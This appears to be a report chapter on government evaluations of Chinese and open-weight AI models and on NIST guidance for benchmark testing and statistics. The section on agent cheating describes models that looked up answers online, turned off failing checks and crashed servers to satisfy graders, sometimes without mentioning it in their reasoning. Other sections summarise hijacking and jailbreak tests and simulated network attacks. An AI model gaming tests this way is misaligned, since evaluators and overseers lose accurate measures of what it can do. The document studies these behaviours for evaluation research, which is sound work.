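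Both arguments are right about different things, but evaluation has narrowed less in practice than the plan's wording suggests. The deletions haven't happened yet, and the consortium still has groups on risks and on misinformation. For anyone who wants broader tests, the most useful part of the plan may be the phrase "compliance with existing law" in the task on federal agencies, since existing law includes the civil rights acts. An agency could cite that phrase as grounds for testing a hiring or benefits system for discrimination, and could ask NIST for help with the method.

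## US government evaluations of Chinese models

On September 30, 2025, ten weeks after the White House told the US center to examine Chinese models, the center published its first evaluation of them. It covered DeepSeek, whose R1 model had briefly driven down US stocks early that year. The center had not compared American models with an adversary's before, and it has since changed its methods considerably.

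### The first DeepSeek report

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It ran 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Developers in both countries have since released much better models, so these results describe AI as it was in 2025.

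The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI also compared what models cost to reach a similar level of performance, because the price per token (a word or piece of a word) is a poor guide to the cost of a job. Companies charge by the token, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens. On average, one American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini.

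The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In the hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, not the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. When CAISI added a common jailbreaking technique to openly malicious requests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

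On its most disputed measure, CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

### How CAISI scores party narratives

The test in the DeepSeek report had 190 questions, which the models answered in their own words, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI defined the "CCP alignment score" in December 2025, when it published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The score is the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. If a question about Xinjiang has four talking points attached and the answer agrees with one of them, the answer scores 25%. CAISI averages these scores over all the questions, so a score of 26%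 doesn't mean that 26% of the answers were propaganda.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528. It scored only 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic, so an American company using the model in English would see little of the behavior being measured. CAISI warned readers not to compare these scores with those from September because it had since added questions and talking points.

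The score depends on which talking points are on the list and which claims are judged misleading. NIST's summary doesn't name the people who made these decisions, and says only that CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. A US government body was responsible for deciding which Chinese claims counted against a model, whoever drafted the list.

That matters less for some questions than for others. A model that denies the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 is wrong about a fact, and evaluators in any country could check it. Taiwan's status is harder to evaluate because governments disagree about it, partly over law and values. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a ten-question benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty that all six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both English and Chinese, and its written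 reasoning included a line about conveying "the core position of the One China principle". This is good evidence that R1 follows Beijing's line, but calling its answers wrong requires a further judgment about Taiwan's status.

In its narrative test, CAISI checked both American and Chinese models, but only for Chinese talking points, so a model that repeated every claim the US government makes about itself could get a perfect score.

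CAISI's definition would also seem to give a score of zero to a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen at all, because the model repeats no talking points, even though it is heavily censored. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) measured refusals directly by comparing requests about China with requests about other countries, which doesn't require anyone to write a correct answer. In English, DeepSeek's model refused 90% of the requests about China and 11% of those about other countries. Kimi K2.6 refused 85% and 11%.

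Matched questions also make a one-sided test fairer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired 32 prompts on subjects sensitive in China with Western parallels. For example, it matched Tiananmen with the shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese version but answered the parallel. Gemini 3.1 Flash, the Western control, answered all 64 prompts neutrally. The paired events differ in scale and in how much each government cares about them now, but the comparison does separate political censorship from a general reluctance to discuss violence.

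Another approach is to measure how far a model's answers differ from those of other models, without using a list of talking points. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and found that R1 stood out in all ten categories. But most of the other models were Western, and the paper acknowledges that Eastern ones might have given a different result. It also found that the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service didn't stand out. A narrative score therefore applies to a particular version of a model on a particular server, and a buyer could easily get a different one.

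Hardly anyone doubts that Chinese models censor their answers, but there is a dispute about how to measure it. In June 2025, China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* cited data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled version yet. CAISI later called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. A test limited to questions about China would miss party messaging in answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports an experiment with questions about other countries' politics. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question.

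The assessments CAISI published in 2026 of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not include a narrative test. The plan called for such results "as appropriate", so the center is free to stop publishing them.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI (2026) concluded in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. In 2025 CAISI had mostly compared scores one benchmark at a time, but this time it combined them into a single measure of ability using item response theory, a method from educational testing.

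The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, the difference of 460 points gives GPT-5.5 odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. To get the lag in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model with about the same ability as V4. It found GPT-5, which had come out eight months before.

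The formula assumes that one kind of ability underlies every task, and V4's results fit that badly:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (three tests) | 96–97% | 96–100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
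| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

V4 was nearly level in mathematics and far behind in hacking. CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight, so V4's result on one set of abstract puzzles counted as much as its results on all three mathematics tests combined. A group that cared mainly about mathematics could have reported a much smaller gap from the same results. Lambert (2026) had warned the month before, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, that describing the gap with a single number hides which abilities differ. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

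V4 did poorly on the two benchmarks that aren't public, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used. One possible reason is that developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores on those tests but not on private ones. Another is that these two benchmarks measure things V4 is bad at. The results can't separate the two explanations, though V4's weak score on public hacking puzzles suggests that the second is at least partly right.

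CAISI contrasted its finding with DeepSeek's own results, which CAISI said put V4 level with models only two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper conceded that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

The cost comparison changed too, and this time it favored DeepSeek. To choose an American reference model, CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the full cost of tasks that both models had solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The method leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which would matter to a customer who also pays for them.

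### GLM-5.2 and the new security tests

NIST released the next assessment on July 17. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model, from another Beijing company, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On cyber tasks it was closer to the American frontier, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

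To help the model perform at its best, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and checked that it was running the model correctly by reproducing two of the company's published scores. For mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The hijacking test had also become more demanding. CAISI took 31 publicly known attacks and hid them in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, it chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured the model's resistance on another set. None of the 31 attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran its automated search for new attacks, though only for one malicious task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. These results count against the conclusion, which a reader might have drawn from the DeepSeek report in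 2025, that Chinese models in general were easy to hijack.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks CAISI tried. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on ten real software flaws without describing the purpose as malicious. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI scored those answers for detail, not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counted as much as a correct one.

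CAISI tested the American models with all the protections their customers get, including separate programs that screen requests. It tested GLM-5.2 with only the refusals built into the model. This comparison is fair for someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it unchanged. A company that added its own screening would have a safer system than the one CAISI tested. An attacker could instead remove the refusals, so CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

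Other testers rank the model's security differently. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*, from the security vendor F5, ranks GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 models for capability but 24th on the CASI security index. The two evaluations are compatible if most of the models ranked above it are American, or if CASI gives more weight to something other than hijacking and known jailbreaks. Even then, buyers would get very different impressions of the model depending on which evaluation they saw.

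### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and the British and American institutes published a joint assessment a week later, before anyone could download the model. The institutes could run only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they called their results preliminary.

UK AISI (the UK institute) and CAISI used ExploitBench as the main benchmark in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model starts with a flaw and builds the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved this on about 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

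The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps and about 20 machines. The institutes estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

In one of those attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. That is probably the most important result, because an attacker who can run the model cheaply doesn't need it to succeed every time. The simulated network was an easy target, though. It had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a way through. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot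 later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The UK institute made its own estimate that summer, comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whereas CAISI had compared Chinese models with US ones. The UK institute chose this comparison because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its users after release. The gap between open-weight and closed models gives defenders some time to prepare before abilities now found only in closed models become available without safeguards.

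In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the researchers gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them on "The Last Ones" and other simulated networks. They concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Other estimates from 2026 range from three months to about eight:

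| Source | Model | What the estimate covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
| DeepSeek, cited by CFR | DeepSeek V4 | The company's own judgment | 3 to 6 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | At least 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
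| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, cited by F5 | Leading open models | General capability index | 4 on average |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, which is reassuring because they used mostly different tests. But the British headline figure slightly overstates DeepSeek's ability. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. The researchers considered their network results weaker evidence than their short-task results because they had fewer network results. They also thought they had slightly underestimated the open models because they made no special effort to elicit the models' full abilities.

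In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) described CAISI's V4 result as a widening gap. This and the British finding that the gap had narrowed can both be true, because a gap in months isn't the same as a gap in ability. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 had 999 points in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 had 1260 in April. A Chinese model that matched Opus 4.6 in June would be four months behind it, but 261 points behind GPT-5.5. The UK institute warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in cyber ability it saw in April.

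Price may matter to attackers as much as the lag does. At advertised prices, one full run on the simulated network cost the UK institute about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. They could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

### Whether the comparisons serve trade policy

Critics' best evidence is Lutnick's statement that the 2025 report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios reported that members of Congress used the report to support banning DeepSeek from government devices.

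Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report industrial policy presented as science. He pointed out that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware, and that a model running on your own computer sends nothing to China. He thought the report blurred this with the real risk of sending private data to DeepSeek's servers. He also objected that CAISI used private benchmarks, didn't test American models for American bias, and left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. (Hartford makes open models without the usual refusals, so he has a stake in how people see them.)

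He is right about the missing bias test, and largely right about open models. CAISI included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary doesn't give its jailbreak rate separately, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between 94% and 8% is due to the models being Chinese and how much to their being open. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how easily it can be jailbroken. In English, jailbreaks overcame 75% of the Chinese models' initial refusals and 41% of the American models'. But the American figures ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81% for GPT-4o, which did worse than three of the four Chinese models.

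Hartford's point about backdoors is weaker than it looks, because they are so hard to detect that finding none is only mildly reassuring. Hijacking is a danger even when a model runs locally. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email can leak its user's passwords, wherever its developer is based.

The 2026 assessments are harder to dismiss as trade policy. CAISI reported that V4 was usually cheaper than the closest American model. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every known hijacking attack CAISI tried and that some of the model's cyber abilities were only months behind. An agency trying to discourage the use of Chinese models would have had good reason to omit these findings. The UK institute, which has no obvious interest in American sales, put its name to the Kimi K3 results and found similar gaps in its own tests.

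CAISI also said it finalized its benchmarks before seeing V4's results, which would prevent it from picking ones that made V4 look bad. It was less careful in presenting the results. Its chart comparing them with DeepSeek's includes only benchmarks on which V4 lagged, and the near ties appear only in the full table. Overall, the measurements look honest, and politics has more influence on which models CAISI examines and how officials describe the results.

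### What an outside team could reproduce

Others can check much of CAISI's work, which is its best defense against the charge of bias. The weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are public, and so are most of the benchmarks CAISI used to measure their abilities, including two it built from hacking puzzles and a mathematics tournament. CAISI published its settings and token budgets, and for most agent tests it used a standard agent from the UK institute's Inspect. A team with enough computing power could rerun those tests on the Chinese models and should get similar scores.

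Scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ between evaluations. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. Six days later, the joint assessment reported a score of 24% without explaining the difference.

The American models' results are harder to check because CAISI ran its ability tests on versions that ordinary customers can't get. These had some safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. An outside team using the public versions would probably see more refusals and measure a smaller gap between the leading American models and the Chinese ones.

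Outsiders also can't run the private tests, which include PortBench, the hijacking test and both sets of safeguard questions. CAISI has a good reason to keep them private, but outsiders therefore can't check some of its most informative results. In May it promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would let others build a similar test. If they found the same gap with different tasks, that would be better evidence than a repeat of CAISI's own test.

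Outside teams have already started testing the cyber capabilities of Chinese models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests, from short technical tasks to open-ended searches for flaws in real software. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did not need permission from Z.ai or either government. The model did best on the short tasks, a pattern the UK institute also found.

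## US draft guidance on benchmark tests and their statistics (NIST AI 800-2 and 800-3)

Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model and report different scores, as happened with GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in July 2026. The teams may have used different settings, or the difference may be partly due to chance. Two documents that NIST published earlier that year help evaluators tell these causes apart. NIST AI 800-2, released on January 30, is a draft on automated benchmark tests, and NIST AI 800-3, released in February, is a finished report on the statistics of such tests.

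NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives preliminary, voluntary advice, mainly for technical staff who build, use or test AI systems. The center started with automated benchmarks, in which a program scores the answers, sometimes with the help of another language model, because they are useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money. It planned to cover other kinds of evaluation later. Of the draft's nine practices, two cover objectives, four cover running the test and three cover results.

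### Setting objectives and choosing benchmarks

Before choosing questions, evaluators should write down which ability they want to measure and the intended use of the result, as Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The intended use affects which statistic they need. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the center's remark that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

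Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 5% of its attempts. A company that wants a dependable coding assistant would consider that a failure. But an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. The average success rate, which is the right figure for the company, would therefore understate the risk of an attack.

The evaluator then selects benchmarks and records what each one measures and whether that is the ability of interest or a proxy for it. Skill at hacking puzzles, for example, is only a proxy for the ability to attack real companies. The evaluator should also consider contamination, which happens when the test questions were in the model's training data.

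According to Smith, the center thinks automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks that stay stable over time and have answers a program can verify. They work less well for subjective judgments, changing situations and tasks that people do with a model. Evaluators who follow this advice will sometimes decide not to use a benchmark. If they do use benchmarks, their report should state the objective, how the results are meant to be used and why they chose each benchmark.

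### Running the test

An evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures for a test, including the prompts, the tools, the model's settings and the scoring rule. The center gives four principles for designing one: comparability between models, external validity (the test should resemble real use), cost control, and performance optimization (its term for elicitation).

These principles can conflict. For example, the center tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt from the model's developer. Giving every model the same prompt would have made the conditions more alike but understated what GLM-5.2 could do. Because neither choice suits every purpose, the evaluator has to document the settings so that readers can judge the choice for themselves.

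Agents have even more settings. The Box Commons, a small group that wants independent certification of AI agents, praises the center in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) for covering the scaffold around the agent, its budget of tokens, time and money, and when an open-ended task should stop. Evaluators can also run a sensitivity analysis, in which they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a prompt, and see how much the score changes.

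The other three practices are ordinary software work: writing the evaluation code, running it while tracking the results, and debugging it. Debugging can catch faults such as a scoring program that expects "B" and marks "(b)" wrong. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the same steps and refers readers to the US draft for details of the code.

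The center singled out internet access as an especially important setting because a model that can search the web may find the answers instead of working them out.

### How agents cheat

The center had already found agents cheating in its own evaluations. In November 2025, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman described on NIST's research blog how the center had built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for such cases. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. This includes solution contamination, where the model finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

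| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs with a successful cheat (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

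NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough for one puzzle, searched it for the letters that begin every answer from that competition, and submitted what it found. o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a software check fail, but it turned off the check instead. GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server endless random data, which took the server offline and counted as a success.

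Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none of the guesses was right. Of 11 models, only GPT-5 and o3 solved Cybench puzzles by finding answers online, and GPT-5 did so more often than the older o3. If newer models are better at cheating, a benchmark will make progress look faster than it is.

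All these models are now out of date, but the problem has persisted. In July 2026, the UK institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop. Asking the models about it didn't reliably reveal the cheating, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it, so evaluators have to check what an agent did.

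NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using language models to review transcripts, because no one can read thousands of long ones and a few spot checks will probably miss something that happens in one out of 300. The center's staff began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and narrowed the rules after checking the results by hand. The reviewers were more accurate when given the intended solution for comparison. The center also combined the judgments of several models, since any one of them makes occasional mistakes.

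Prevention is harder because agents have legitimate uses for the internet. They mostly used it to install software, and on cyber tasks they also consulted documentation, as a human expert would. The center decided to run its coding tests offline and to let agents in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites.

The center also rewrote its instructions to agents on CVE-Bench. It had told them not to look up any further details of a vulnerability, but it thought they should be free to download the target's source code, as human researchers do. Under the new rules, agents may do this, but crashing the server by any route other than the specified flaw counts as a failure. The center recommends enforcing such rules through transcript review or in the scoring, since a model that ignores them could otherwise score higher than one that follows them.

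The center's investigation also showed the value of published transcripts. By reading other evaluators' transcripts, staff discovered that they had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify whether to allow access.

### Analyzing and reporting the results

In the last part of the AI 800-2 draft, the center advises evaluators to report uncertainty, for instance as a standard error (the typical size of the error that chance causes in a score) or a confidence interval (a range that allows for such error). It says scores vary by chance because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions and because the benchmark could have included different questions. Prompt format and the test environment also affect scores, and the statistics may not account for them, as researchers at Princeton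 University noted when quoting this part of the draft.

Standard errors don't account for cheating either. If an agent can find the answer online every time, ten trials will precisely measure its ability to look up the answer rather than the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

The center also asks evaluators to share the details of their tests and to consider reporting results for individual questions as well as the total. It describes releasing transcripts as an "emerging" practice.

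The final practice is to make qualified claims, such as "the model scored 70% on these 200 chemistry questions, offline, with ten trials each," rather than "the model has a graduate's knowledge of chemistry." The center's own chart of its DeepSeek V4 results didn't fully follow this practice because it left out the near ties.

### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a claim of 70% accuracy can mean. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions of the kind the benchmark samples. A single score can estimate both, but with different margins of error.

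On a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions, a model has a 95% chance of getting each of 100 questions right and a 45% chance on each of the other 100, so its true benchmark accuracy is 70%. The evaluator doesn't know these chances and has to estimate the accuracy from the model's answers.

Two quantities determine the standard errors. Call the luck in answering W. It is the average of p(1 − p) over all the questions, where p is the chance of a correct answer:

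W = (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 2 = 0.1475

Call the spread between questions B. It is the variance of p, and here every question is 0.25 away from the average of 0.70:

B = 0.25² = 0.0625

With n questions and k trials of each, the standard errors are:

- Fixed benchmark: √(W / nk)
- Wider class: √((B + W/k) / n)

Repeating each question divides W by the number of trials but doesn't change B. The extra trials give more information about how the model handles those questions, but none about other questions the benchmark could have included.

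| Test | Standard error, fixed benchmark | Standard error, wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 trial each | 2.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 200 questions, 10 trials each | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 200 questions, unlimited trials | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 questions, 1 trial each | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Ten trials cut the error for the fixed benchmark by about two thirds, but the error for the wider class by only about two fifths. No amount of repetition can bring the error for the wider class below 1.8 points. An evaluator who can afford 2,000 answers and wants to generalize should therefore ask 2,000 different questions once each, if that many good questions exist. (In the last row, the fixed benchmark is the larger set of questions.)

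Repeated trials are still useful for calculating the standard error on the fixed benchmark. Many evaluators calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. With one trial per question, that gives about 3.2 points here, which is right for the wider class but too large for the fixed benchmark. The evaluator couldn't calculate the correct figure of 2.7 points from single answers, because one answer doesn't show how often the model would get that question right.

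The distinction also matters when comparing models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider class. Suppose a second model scores 3 points higher than the first after ten trials, with similar standard errors. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points on the fixed benchmark and 2.8 on the wider class. The second model is very probably better at these 200 questions, but the evidence that it is better at such questions in general is weak. Comparing the models question by question could strengthen that evidence if both tend to do badly on the same questions, since much of the luck in the choice of questions would cancel out.

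This helps interpret GLM-5.2's two scores on ExploitBench, 21.4% from the center alone and 24% from the joint assessment. The center's margin of 0.9 points almost certainly applies only to the fixed benchmark, because 41 tasks are too few to support such a small margin for a wider set of tasks. The joint score was 2.6 points higher, which is a large difference to arise by chance, so the testers probably used different settings.

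The formulas for the wider class, and most claims about generalized accuracy, assume that the questions are a random sample. Benchmark authors often collect whatever questions they can find or write, and no standard error corrects for that.

### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend another way to estimate generalized accuracy, a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple form it is:

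log(pₘᵢ / (1 − pₘᵢ)) = βₘ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here pₘᵢ is the chance that model m answers question i correctly. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. βₘ is the model's ability, and uᵢ measures how easy the question is, with negative values for hard questions. In the second part of the formula, the values of uᵢ follow a bell curve centered on zero, and σ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty.

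A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering an average question (u = 0) correctly. The chance rises to 88% on an easier question (u = 1) and falls to 50% on a harder one (u = −1). The evaluator averages these chances over the whole bell curve of u to get the model's generalized accuracy, which is about 70% if σ is 1.

The model is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed numbers and question difficulties as random draws from a larger population. The center used the same curve to rank DeepSeek V4, but wrote ability as θ instead of βₘ and difficulty as δ instead of −uᵢ.

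NIST described these models as established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation, though some evaluators were already using them. In *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark based on mass-casualty emergencies, each model answered every question nine times under different prompts and wordings. The analysis accounted for each question's difficulty, because nine answers to one question are less informative than answers to nine different questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also includes a random effect for each prompt, to account for repeated runs. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the random effect represents the scientific paper under review rather than an exam question.

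The extra precision depends on the assumptions. In the example with 200 questions, the difficulties form two clumps, which a single bell curve would describe badly. NIST says the mixed model offers some ways to check its assumptions, and that a poor fit can reveal problems with a benchmark. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead describes a system's success rates with a mixture of several distributions, which can fit clumps. Its estimates from five trials per task closely matched those from 80.

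### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on 22 frontier models. They used three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages).

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but confidence intervals of different widths. For the fixed benchmark, the simple average gave much wider intervals than a method that makes proper use of repeated trials. For the wider class of questions, the simple average again gave the widest intervals, the method using repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The mixed model therefore adds little for an evaluator who only wants the score, but it helps one who needs to know whether a small difference between AI models is real and can't add many more questions.

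The mixed model also showed that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers had labeled each question's difficulty, from hard undergraduate level to expert level, but these labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. The median difficulty was about the same for all three labels. NIST suggested that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, a claim that a model "can answer expert-level questions" is less meaningful than it seems if it relies on those labels.

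On BIG-Bench Hard, the researchers compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One has word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more from question to question on the table problems, while on the logic problems models were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another.

The average doesn't show how much a model's answers to the same question vary, which matters to users. Asking a logic question several times and taking the most common answer could help, provided the model is usually right. It would help less with the table problems, where a model is more likely to repeat its mistake. Evaluators would also divide their budgets differently, since extra trials improve the estimate more for the logic problems and extra questions improve it more for the table problems.

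### What commenters wanted changed

The center invited comments on AI 800-2 until March 31, 2026, and said it didn't plan to publish them. The comments discussed here are public because the commenters posted them.

The Princeton University researchers liked the draft's structure but thought it treated reliability as an extra. They had studied 14 frontier models in over 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved only slightly. They wanted evaluators to measure four aspects of it:

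- **Consistency:** whether an agent behaves the same way each time it does the same task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with faults and with a rewording of its instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows.

They gave the example of two agents with the same accuracy, one that always fails at the same tasks and one that fails at different tasks each time. The owner can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails at, but can't do this with the second. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful to a person who checks its work but unfit to work alone.

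The center had presented the number of trials mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. The researchers argued that several runs per task should be a basic requirement, and used five in their own study. Their argument is convincing, and evaluators who already run several trials can act on it with little extra work, because the same data can show consistency. Measuring predictability takes more care. The researchers found that errors in the answer key of a customer-service benchmark had made agents look overconfident when they were right.

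They also wanted any serious safety evaluation to require transcripts. In their own transcripts, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores had not shown.

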